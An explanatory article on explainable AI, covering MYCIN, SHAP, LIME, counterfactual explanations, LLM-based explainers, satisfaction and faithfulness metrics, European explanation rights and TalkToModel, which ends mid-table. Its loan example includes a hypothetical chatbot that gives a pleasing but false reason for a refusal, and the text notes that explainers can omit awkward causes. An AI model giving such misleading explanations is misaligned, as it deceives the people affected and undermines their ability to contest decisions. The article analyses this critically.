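# Can AI systems explain other AI systems' outputs to users' satisfaction?

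## What does it mean for one AI system to explain another's output?

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of this work is about why a system gave a particular result in a particular case. Few people could work that out by inspecting the system, so developers build a second piece of software to explain the result. That software can be a short statistical routine that prints a bar chart, or a large language model (a program such as ChatGPT, trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text) that discusses the result with the user. Sometimes the system that produced the result also produces the explanation.

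In an invented example, a lender uses a model to score every loan application from 0 to 1 and approves those that score 0.50 or more. An applicant with a decent salary asks for £10,000 but has no credit history, having never borrowed before. The model scores the application 0.30, the lender refuses it, and the applicant wants to know why.

The scoring model here is the *target system*, the system whose output needs explaining. The *explainer* is whatever produces the explanation, and the *user* is the person who receives it. Here the user is the applicant, but a loan officer who can overrule the score would also be a user, with different needs. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three things an explanation might do for the person affected by a decision: help them understand it, give them grounds to contest it, and show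 what they could change to get a different answer next time. Lenders also have a legal interest in explanations, because American credit law requires them to communicate their reasons for certain decisions (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*).

### A program that could recite its rules

One older kind of program could answer "why" mostly by keeping track of the rules it had used. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised physicians on identifying and treating bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from human experts. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), it is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8.

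MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It tried the rules that could settle the goal, and when a rule needed a fact that no other rule could supply, it prompted the physician for it. It kept a record of each goal and each rule it had tried. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes two commands that let the physician move through this record. WHY moved up a level to the goal that a question served, and HOW moved down to the evidence behind a conclusion.

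In one worked example, MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints Rule 037: the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY shows that Rule 003 uses the family to work out the organism's identity. When the physician asks HOW the program established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 027. When the physician asks HOW it established the staining result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

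MYCIN's explanation feature began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team realised that physicians might find an English version useful. Because the explanation was a translation of the rule that had just run, it was unlikely to misrepresent the calculation. It still left some users unsatisfied because MYCIN had no record of the medical reasons behind its rules. It could show a student that a conclusion followed from a rule, but not why the rule was sound.

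### Why most current models have no rules to recite

A neural network has nothing comparable to print. It turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic using numbers called parameters, and training adjusts those parameters until the outputs fit the examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". If the network treats a missing credit history as a bad sign, nobody wrote that rule down, and the tendency may be spread over a great many parameters, each of which also affects other things. Printing every multiplication that led to the score of 0.30 would not help the applicant understand it.

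Models other than neural networks can also be hard to understand. Many lenders use XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A person can read any one of the trees, but the sum of hundreds is much harder to follow.

One solution is to use an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a strict version of this requirement, under which a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A short checklist with points for income and repayment record would pass. Size matters more than type in this test, and Lipton argues that a very deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. More recent work, such as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*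 (2026), keeps the size condition, and counts decision trees as something a person can work through only because the researchers limit their depth.

The alternative is a *post hoc explanation*, which is computed after the output without changing the target system. Lipton observes that people explain themselves in much the same way. They give reasons for their decisions, often useful ones, though nobody can inspect the workings of their brains. Like the reasons people give, a post hoc explanation can be sensible and helpful without being *faithful*, that is, without accurately describing what drove the output.

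### Dividing up the score

The most common post hoc explanation of a model like the lender's is a *feature attribution*: a score for how much each input pushed the output up or down. Suppose the average application gets 0.60. An attribution for the refused applicant might then run:

0.60 (baseline) + 0.05 (income) − 0.30 (missing credit history) − 0.05 (loan size) = 0.30

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which follows this pattern. The baseline is the score one would expect knowing nothing about the applicant, and the contributions add up to the difference between that baseline and the actual score.

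A feature's contribution usually depends on what else one already knows. Suppose that learning the applicant's income first raises the expected score by 0.10, but learning it after finding out that the credit history is missing adds nothing. Learning that the history is missing lowers the score by 0.25 if it comes before the income and by 0.35 if it comes after, so it is unclear which figures are right.

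SHAP uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who has already joined. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature joins, taken over every order in which the features could join. Three features can join in six orders. Income adds 0.10 in the three orders where it comes before credit history and 0 in the three where it comes after, so its value is +0.05. The same averaging gives −0.30 for the missing history. Loan size subtracts 0.05 in every order, so its value is −0.05.

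In general, for a model with M features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!) × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected output when one knows only the features in S. The fraction is just the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only the Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The contributions must sum to the model's actual output. A feature that is absent from the explanation's simplified version of the input must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature matters more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution must not fall.

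The proof settles how to divide the score but doesn't make the parts easy to interpret. In the example, the +0.05 for income is the average of 0.10 and 0. For this applicant, whose history is missing, income made no difference once the other inputs were included. It would be an understandable mistake for the applicant to read "+0.05" as "my salary helped a little".

There are practical compromises too. Geng and colleagues worked with loan records that had 24 features, which can be present or absent in about 16.8 million combinations, so software generally samples the combinations or exploits known structure in the model. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the results. This often assumes that the features are independent of one another, although income and loan size, for example, probably aren't.

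LIME, the other widely used method, takes a different route to the same sort of list. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, treat the target as a black box that they can question as often as they like. For the loan, LIME would make thousands of altered copies of the application and collect the model's score for each. It would then fit a simple formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the real application. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

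L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches the target f near the case x, πₓ sets what counts as near, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights in the simple formula are the explanation. So SHAP divides up the gap between this applicant's score and the average, while LIME describes how the score behaves in the neighbourhood of this applicant.

The width of the neighbourhood is a judgement call, and if the target behaves erratically even close to the case, no simple formula will fit. LIME's weights also need not add up to the score. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure returns the Shapley values under one particular weighting, but the original version uses a weighting chosen by rule of thumb.

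A list of weights can still reveal a problem that a classifier's accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about atheism or Christianity. The classifier got 94% of its test messages right, but the explanation for one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

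### Saying what would have changed the answer

An applicant who doesn't care how the score divides up may want a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what change to the input would have changed the output: "With two years of repayments on record, your score would have been 0.55 and we would have approved the loan." Wachter and colleagues define it as a statement that the system gave one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have given another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible.

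Only running the model again on the altered application shows what score it would get (here, 0.55). The attribution can't show this, because removing the −0.30 to get 0.60 is just arithmetic on averages. A new run is also enough to check the claim, so nobody has to understand the model's internal state, which, as Wachter and colleagues say, may consist of millions of interconnected variables.

A decision usually has more than one true counterfactual. Perhaps one year of repayments and a loan of £5,000 would also have led to approval, with a score of 0.51. Someone has to choose which counterfactual to show, and the smallest change isn't always the most useful, because some things are easier to change than others. For example, the model might have approved the applicant had they been ten years older, but they can't act on that.

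### Four arrangements

All of these methods produce numbers or bare statements. Language models can instead give users explanations in prose and answer their follow-up questions. Explainers that use language models differ mainly in what information they have available.

In the most cautious sense, the explainer only translates. A method such as SHAP computes the attributions, and a language model puts them into words. *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast of a household's electricity use, for which the raw output might read "lag_1: +0.23, weekofyear: -0.15, holiday_count: +0.08". The language model would then say that high use last week pushes the forecast up, the time of year pulls it down, and a holiday raises it slightly. For the loan, it would say that the missing credit history counted heavily against the applicant. If it added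 "because we could not tell whether you repay your debts", it would be giving a reason that the attribution of −0.30 does not contain. That reason may well be true of lenders in general, and the language model could have learned it from text about lending.

An explainer can also work with only the target's inputs and outputs. It gets the application and the score of 0.30, possibly with some other applications and their scores, and has to infer what affected the score. Geng and colleagues tested language models with a ranking of the features and then without one. LIME also uses only inputs and outputs, but it queries the target thousands of times. A language model given a handful of cases has much less evidence about this lender's model, and may rely partly on what usually matters in lending.

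The explainer can also read the target's internal activity. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to turn them into text. The method, set out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains two modules together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a language model to take activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. In one demonstration, the target is a model that gives hints about a secret word, "tree", but never says it. The researchers run the target on a prompt, copy its activations into the second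 model's input and ask for the word, which the second model names. Any approach of this kind needs access to the target's internals, which a refused applicant doesn't have and an outside auditor may not have.

Finally, the target can explain itself. If the lender had used a language model to assess the application, it could ask that model for its reasons, and the reply would be a *self-explanation*. Barez and colleagues describe this as a continuation of what MYCIN did, but MYCIN printed rules from a record of what it had run. A language model instead generates more text, and nothing forces that text to match the computation behind its first answer. The reason to ask anyway is that the model may have *privileged access*, meaning information about its own workings that an outside observer lacks.

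Researchers can test an explanation without examining the model's internals. In the experiments in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answers a question, such as one about a patient's risk of heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then uses the explanation to predict what the first would say about a related case. If the explanation improves the predictions, it contains some information about how the first model behaves.

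## What would make an explanation satisfactory?

A refused applicant, a loan officer and a judge could read the same explanation of the score of 0.30 and disagree about whether it was good, because each wants something different from it. Researchers and courts use at least five standards: whether the explanation pleases the user, improves their understanding of the target system, is faithful, helps them make a better decision, and enables the person affected to contest the result. These standards are easy to confuse because a good explanation should meet all of them, but an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

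### One refusal, judged five ways

Suppose the lender's chatbot tells the applicant, politely and clearly, that £10,000 is too much to borrow on their income. The explanation sounds reasonable and satisfies the applicant, but it is false. The size of the loan took only 0.05 off the score, so the model would have refused them even without that deduction. The applicant mistakenly thinks they understand the refusal, and if they apply again for £5,000, they will be refused again.

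The SHAP attribution has the opposite problem, because the applicant may misread the +0.05 for income even if every figure is right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether the explanation helps users do what they set out to do). Sun warns that a readable but unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence in an output.

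A loan officer who can overrule the score needs to know whether the applicant would repay, and knowing exactly how the model arrived at 0.30 may not be enough to tell. Knowing that the model is often wrong about first-time borrowers might help more, although it would not explain the refusal. In a controlled study with 272 participants, Wang (2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*) compared five ways of communicating an AI system's performance. Stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Describing its performance on similar past cases did, but participants did not report understanding the system any better.

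A true counterfactual may not help someone contest a decision. Telling a loan applicant that two years of repayments on record would have led to approval gives them a plan for applying again, but no reason to think the lender made a mistake.

### What people expect, and whether they get it

Much of the thinking about what users want from an explainer comes from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller reviewed more than 250 papers on the subject from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

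Miller found that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else, which philosophers call the foil. "Why did you refuse me?" may mean "Why didn't you approve me, as I expected?" or "Why did you refuse me when you approved my sister, who earns less?" If the sister has never borrowed either, the missing credit history answers only the first question. SHAP always uses the average application, with its score of 0.60, as the foil, and few applicants have that comparison in mind. A counterfactual explanation is closer to what they asked because it compares the refusal with an approval. It is also easy to follow. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, cite research suggesting that between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about how past events could have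 gone differently. There are now several hundred algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations, according to *Imaginative Thought*, a psychology review.

People also explain an event by picking out one or two of its many causes, often ones that are unusual or that somebody could have controlled. They expect the same of others, so they may see a list of contributions from 24 features as only the material for an explanation. They tend to prefer causes to statistics, so telling the applicant that lenders refuse most people with no credit history would not explain much. Finally, explanation is part of a conversation in which the speaker allows for what the listener already knows, and the listener can ask for more.

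All this describes what people find natural, but an explanation can sound natural and be wrong. Selecting which causes to mention also lets an explainer deliberately leave out the awkward ones.

Researchers mostly measure users' satisfaction by asking them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Robert Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and they introduce the *explanation satisfaction scale* to measure it. People who have used a system rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with eight statements, including that they understand how the tool works, that the explanation has enough detail, that it seems complete, and that it lets them judge when to trust the tool. The applicant who heard that the loan was too large could agree with all eight.

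Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) reviewed 15 earlier surveys in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* and found four widely accepted groups of criteria: model performance, the explanation's fidelity to the model, user satisfaction, and appropriate trust, meaning how well users can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones and act accordingly. They point out that users may find explanations highly satisfying yet still miss the system's errors. None of the surveys gave a threshold for any of the criteria, so a study can show that one explainer produces more appropriate trust than another without showing that either produces enough.

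### Why the answer is right, and why the model gave it

A request to explain an answer is often ambiguous, because it can mean why the answer is right or how the model produced it. A language model asked why 91 is not a prime number will probably reply that 91 is 7 × 13. That fully explains why the answer is right, but it may have nothing to do with how the model produced it. The model could have learned a list of primes from its training text. In the loan case, "people with no credit history default more often" would be a reason for refusing, while "the missing history took 0.30 off the score" describes what the model did.

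Many users care mainly about the answer. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, cites two studies in which participants wanted to understand the output but not the model itself. "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works," a resident physician told researchers. That attitude is sensible for someone with a patient to treat, but it leads to poor judgements of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one explanation method because "it fits with my ground truth". The doctor was checking the explanation against medical knowledge, and that check can't show whether it matched the model.

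If a model has reached its answer for a bad reason, a faithful explanation won't match what an expert knows, and that mismatch is useful because it reveals the flaw. For example, one explanation of Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier showed that it relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". A panel scoring explanations for plausibility would have given that explanation a low score.

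An explanation can also lead its readers to agree without being right. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) studied reasoning models, language models that write out a *chain of thought* before they answer. They replaced one model's chain of thought with another's and counted how often different models then gave the same answer. To prevent copying, they first had a separate model delete any explicit statement of the answer. They tested five models on two sets of 100 problems. One set required clinical calculations from patient notes, and the other required finding the instruction that linked a few inputs to their outputs.

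Agreement rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% on the clinical problems and from 54% to 62% on the instruction problems. Some of the new agreement was on wrong answers. The researchers also trained two small models further on the clinical problems using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. For one of them, agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 0.11 to 0.39, but those models' accuracy barely changed (0.30 before, 0.29 after). For the other, agreement and accuracy both improved.

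Pal and colleagues then asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate chains of thought from four setups, two of which used a single model and two of which pieced together sentences from several. Participants rated how clear the reasoning was, how easy it was to follow, and how confident they were that they had understood it. They gave higher ratings to setups whose reasoning transferred better between models, and the ratings correlated more strongly with agreement between models than with accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that four setups are very few for a correlation. Participants also did not use the reasoning to solve problems, because many lacked the medical expertise. But the result is what one would expect if people like explanations that lead clearly to a conclusion. A chain of thought can do that even if the conclusion is false or the original model did not rely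 on the steps it wrote down.

### Testing understanding and decisions

Researchers can test understanding without asking users how they feel. *Counterfactual simulatability* is how well an explanation lets an observer predict the target's output on altered inputs. The observer can be a person or another language model. In its simplest form the score is

(altered inputs on which the observer's prediction matches the target's output) / (altered inputs tried)

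Take the chatbot's false explanation, that the loan was too large for the applicant's income, and a faithful one, that the missing credit history was what mattered. An observer who reads one of them might make these predictions about four altered applications:

| Altered application | Target's decision | Prediction from "loan too large for income" | Prediction from "no credit history" |
|---|---|---|---|
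| £5,000 loan, no history | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Higher salary, no history | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Two years of repayments | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| One year of repayments, £5,000 loan | Approve | Approve | Approve |

The false explanation scores 1 out of 4 and the faithful one scores 4, though the applicant may have liked them equally.

The result depends on which altered inputs the researchers choose. The explanation "We refuse anyone with no credit history who asks for exactly £10,000" would allow correct predictions, but about very few applications. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) therefore reports both precision, the share of predictions that are correct, and generality, how varied the inputs are that the explanation covers. An observer may also guess well without an explanation, so some researchers report a normalised simulatability gain,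 which measures only the improvement the explanation brings.

A high score is evidence of faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the explanation was that the applicant had never held a credit card. Most people with no card also have no credit history, so the observer would do well on ordinary applications. Only an unusual case, such as someone with no card who had paid off a car loan, would reveal that the model was using something else.

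Decisions need a test of their own, since a loan officer could predict the model perfectly and still follow its mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues proposed one in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). The user first decides alone, then sees the AI system's advice, and then makes a final decision. Two measures come out of this:

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases where the user was wrong, the AI was right and the user switched / all cases where the user was wrong and the AI was right

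RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases where the user was right, the AI was wrong and the user held firm / all cases where the user was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a loan officer and the model disagree about ten applications. In six of them the officer is wrong at first and the model is right, and the officer switches to the model's decision in five, so the relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 5/6, or 0.83. In the other four the officer is right at first and the model is wrong, and the officer keeps the original decision in only one, so the relative self-reliance (RSR) is 1/4, or 0.25.

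The advice raised the officer's accuracy from four right answers out of ten to six. But the officer abandoned three of four correct judgements, and would also have got six right by copying the model every time. Copying every time would give a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and ignoring the model would give the reverse. An explanation that only makes people more inclined to agree with the AI will raise RAIR and lower RSR. To improve appropriate reliance, an explanation has to help people tell when to follow the AI and when to keep their own answer.

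Both measures require a known right answer. A lender doesn't usually find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an experiment on loans has to use past cases with known outcomes.

### Different readers

Whether an explanation is satisfactory also depends on who reads it. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bioengineer.org news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms. The patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, possibly because patients, like the loan applicant, want to know what could have made the outcome different. However, satisfaction ratings can't show whether the counterfactuals helped anyone understand the diagnosis.

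Builders and users also want different things from an explanation. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalyses interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines, while the experts cared more about technical characteristics and performance figures. The sample is small, but the mismatch matters because people like these experts decide what an explanation contains.

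Users' experience may matter too. A senior nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that junior staff, who are still learning, need explanations more than senior staff do. Junior staff may also be the least able to spot a bad explanation. In the review of hospital systems, one participant worried that novices would follow recommendations without judging whether they suited the patient.

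### What European law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation. The oldest version of this right is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its binding articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but an explicit right to an explanation appears only in a recital, part of the preamble. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), some scholars saw a full right to explanation in the GDPR, while others saw only a very limited right to information.

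On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. According to the judgment and press release quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for people to see which of their data were used in the decision and how. Providing the algorithm or describing every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. The explanation must enable the person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". The Court suggested that a company might state how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, which is more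 or less a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the relevant authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The ruling therefore covers understanding and contestability, and the words "actually applied" seem to require faithfulness too. A company could not comply by giving a merely pleasing explanation.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If asked, whoever made the decision must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in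 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, may be more useful to a borrower. When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation, put their own case to a human and request a review. The word "involves" makes this broader than the GDPR right, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court narrowed this difference in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

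US law gives no general right to an explanation, but a statute requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used to interpret this to mean that lenders could not excuse themselves by saying a model was too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statutory duty remains.

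Ankolekar (2026) observes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

### Can an explanation show that the decision was wrong?

The Court tied explanation to the ability to challenge a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual technical explanations give people very little they can use to do so.

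They begin by separating three ways of deciding. An ideal lender would lend to exactly those people who will repay. Since no one can know that in advance, the best a lender can do with a set of features x is to lend whenever

p(x) > τ

where p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is a threshold that reflects how much risk the lender accepts. What the lender does in practice is to lend whenever

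p̂(x̃) > τ

where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the information on file. The estimate may be off, the file may contain mistakes, or both. A person who wants the lender to reverse a refusal needs evidence that it departs from one of the better decisions.

A counterfactual explanation doesn't by itself show that the decision a user received was wrong. Someone might ask to borrow £10,000, be refused, and learn that the model would have approved £9,900. If applications that similar deserve the same decision, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, a close counterfactual establishes an error somewhere in the neighbourhood of the application, and they give a counterexample showing that the error need not be about the application itself.

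LIME offers even less. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan raises the score, which seems backwards. If the simple formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates nearby must be wrong, but perhaps not by enough to change any decision. All this assumes that the applicant's intuition is right, and it may not be. People expect a higher income always to count in their favour, but exceptionally high incomes sometimes come with irregular cash flow. Most models also make errors somewhere, so finding one nearby is little evidence about this refusal.

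Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would do better. One is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers it starts from, and other choices would have produced a model that was just as accurate overall but treated some individuals differently. Suppose the lender trains ten such models, and four approve the application while six refuse it. Whichever decision is correct, at least four of the ten models have got it wrong. So, unless the lender has some reason to prefer the model it used, the estimated chance that its decision was wrong is at least

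min(4/10, 6/10) = 0.4

The lender's data may also be wrong, perhaps because a credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name. If the model would have approved the application with the correct data, the lender can hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own model. Or the applicant may have relevant evidence that the model doesn't consider. Someone who has never borrowed, for example, might show ten years of rent paid on time.

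Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals in discrimination cases. An applicant who plans to reapply gains nothing from learning that the model would have approved them had they been ten years older. If the lender is not allowed to use age, however, the applicant needs that information to complain. The characteristics that matter for contesting a decision tend to be ones that people cannot easily change, so a counterfactual chosen to help someone succeed next time will rarely help them challenge the original decision.

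A lender could be right that an applicant would default and still break the law by refusing the loan because of the applicant's age. Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside and ask only whether the lender has fallen short of its own principles. They also look for evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, while Huang and Grote want enough to show a serious possibility of error and trigger a review.

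Even so, Huang and Grote doubt that people will receive the counterfactuals they need. A lender that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can choose ones that are harmless to itself. Disclosing all of them is impractical because combinations of characteristics need checking too. For example, a model might treat an applicant no differently for being white or for being a man, but differently for being a white man. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 counterfactuals. Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation.

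They suggest letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model, up to some limit. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same, calling it "what-if" access, so that people can see what difference a correction to their data would make. Someone whose two years of repayments were filed under a misspelt name could enter the true record, get a score of 0.55, and send the lender that result with their bank statements. The applicant who has never borrowed could run the same query and get the same score, but would have no evidence of repayments to send.

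## How does a conversational system explain a prediction model?

A loan applicant who wants to run what-if queries on a lender's model, or see which inputs mattered, normally needs software and some idea of which method to use. Dashboards offer the methods through tabs and menus, but users still have to know which tab answers their question. A conversational system lets them type the question and selects the method for them.

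*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022; journal version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023) describes a conversational system that explains models that classify records in a table, such as patients or loan applications. Earlier prototypes handled only particular types of explanation. TalkToModel's language models are now very dated, but later systems have kept its main idea of using a language model to interpret the question and ordinary code to calculate the answer.

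### One question through TalkToModel

Suppose the target system predicts diabetes from patients' records, and a user types "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" A language model translates the question into a small formal language:

`filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`

The first part selects the patients over 35, and the second ranks the features by their importance to the model's predictions for those patients and keeps the top three. An engine runs both operations and puts the result into a sentence. Slack and colleagues show the reply to a similar question about the top two features for patients over 30. The reply names the group and then lists glucose and "pedigree function", a score for family history of diabetes.

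The formal language has about two dozen operations. They can select records, change a feature's value, run the model, find counterfactuals or summarise where the model tends to go wrong. Two of them refer to earlier parts of the conversation, so that "what do you predict for them?" applies to the group the user has just mentioned. The language could express 30 of the 31 standard questions that Slack and colleagues checked, which other researchers had drawn from interviews with designers of AI products.

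The translator is T5, an early language model from Google. For each dataset, Slack and colleagues trained it on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and translations, which they generated by filling the blanks in 687 templates with the dataset's feature names and values. While T5 writes a translation, the software gives zero probability to any word that would break the grammar, so every translation will run, even if it is wrong.

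To rank the features, the engine needs attributions, and LIME and SHAP can give different rankings. TalkToModel computes five candidates (SHAP, and LIME with four neighbourhood widths) and keeps the one that does best on a test of fidelity. If the features at the top of a ranking really matter, small changes to them should move the prediction a lot. The score for an explanation φ is

Faith(φ) = Σₖ (1/N) Σₙ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ mₖ)|

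where f(x) is the target's output for the record x, mₖ picks out the k features that φ ranks highest, and εₙ is a small random change that affects only those features. The engine averages over N = 10,000 random changes, and k runs from 1 to half the number of features, rounded down. When a feature is a category, the engine sometimes swaps in a value from the dataset instead. If two candidates are nearly level, it keeps the one whose ranking is more stable when the record changes slightly.

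The loan model has three features, so k is always 1 and the engine tests only the top feature in each ranking. Suppose SHAP puts the missing credit history first and LIME puts the loan size first. If changes to the credit history move the score by 0.07 on average, and changes to the loan size move it by 0.01, the engine keeps SHAP. It never tests the +0.05 for income, which is the figure the applicant was likely to misread. The engine also picks the best of five candidate explanations even if all five are poor.

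Slack and colleagues found that the selected explanations did better than LIME or SHAP alone in almost every comparison. In the diabetes data, changing the selected explanations' top-ranked features moved the prediction by 0.107, compared with 0.083 for SHAP and 0.072 for the best LIME setting. But this measure closely resembles the rule used to select the explanations, which accounts for some of the advantage.

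Some operations don't need an estimate. In a sample conversation, a user asks what would happen if patients over 30 had a body mass index ten points higher. The engine changes the records and runs the model again, and the share of patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. Those figures describe the model's output exactly, but they don't show how gaining weight would affect a real patient.

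Slack and colleagues used templates for the replies because they did not want a language model to invent details. The templates also supply some useful context. For example, one reply includes both the model's error rate for a group of patients (100%) and the size of that group (two patients).

### How often it understood the question

To test the translator, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of three datasets, paid crowd workers to rephrase each one eight times, and discarded the poor versions. A translation counted as correct only if it matched the intended one exactly. The largest version of T5 did best overall:

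| Dataset | Familiar structures | New structures | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 74.6% | 44.6% | 63.5% |
| COMPAS (predicting reoffending) | 76.9% | 24.1% | 66.4% |
| Diabetes | 84.4% | 51.2% | 76.8% |

A question has a familiar structure if its combination of operations appeared in the training examples, even if the features or numbers were different. Accuracy on the credit data fell to less than half when the combination was new. The 24.1% for COMPAS is rough because it comes from only 29 questions.

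People often combine several requests in one question. One test question about the credit data is how likely some people would be to count as good credit risks if they were not unemployed, and why. To answer it, the system has to change the data, calculate a probability and explain the result.

### Comparison with a dashboard

Slack and colleagues then compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard with similar functions. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 graduate students and professionals in the field. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model using one interface and five similar questions using the other, in random order. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age to the model's prediction for a particular patient.

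Most participants preferred TalkToModel. Among the health workers, 82.2% found it easier to use, 77.7% felt more confident in their answers and 73.3% said they would be more likely to use it in future. In the machine-learning group, 84.6% found it easier, but only 53.8% (seven people) said they would be more likely to use it.

The researchers measured performance separately. The last row of this table multiplies the two rows above it:

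| | Health workers, dashboard | Health workers, TalkToModel | Machine-learning group, dashboard | Machine-learning group, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
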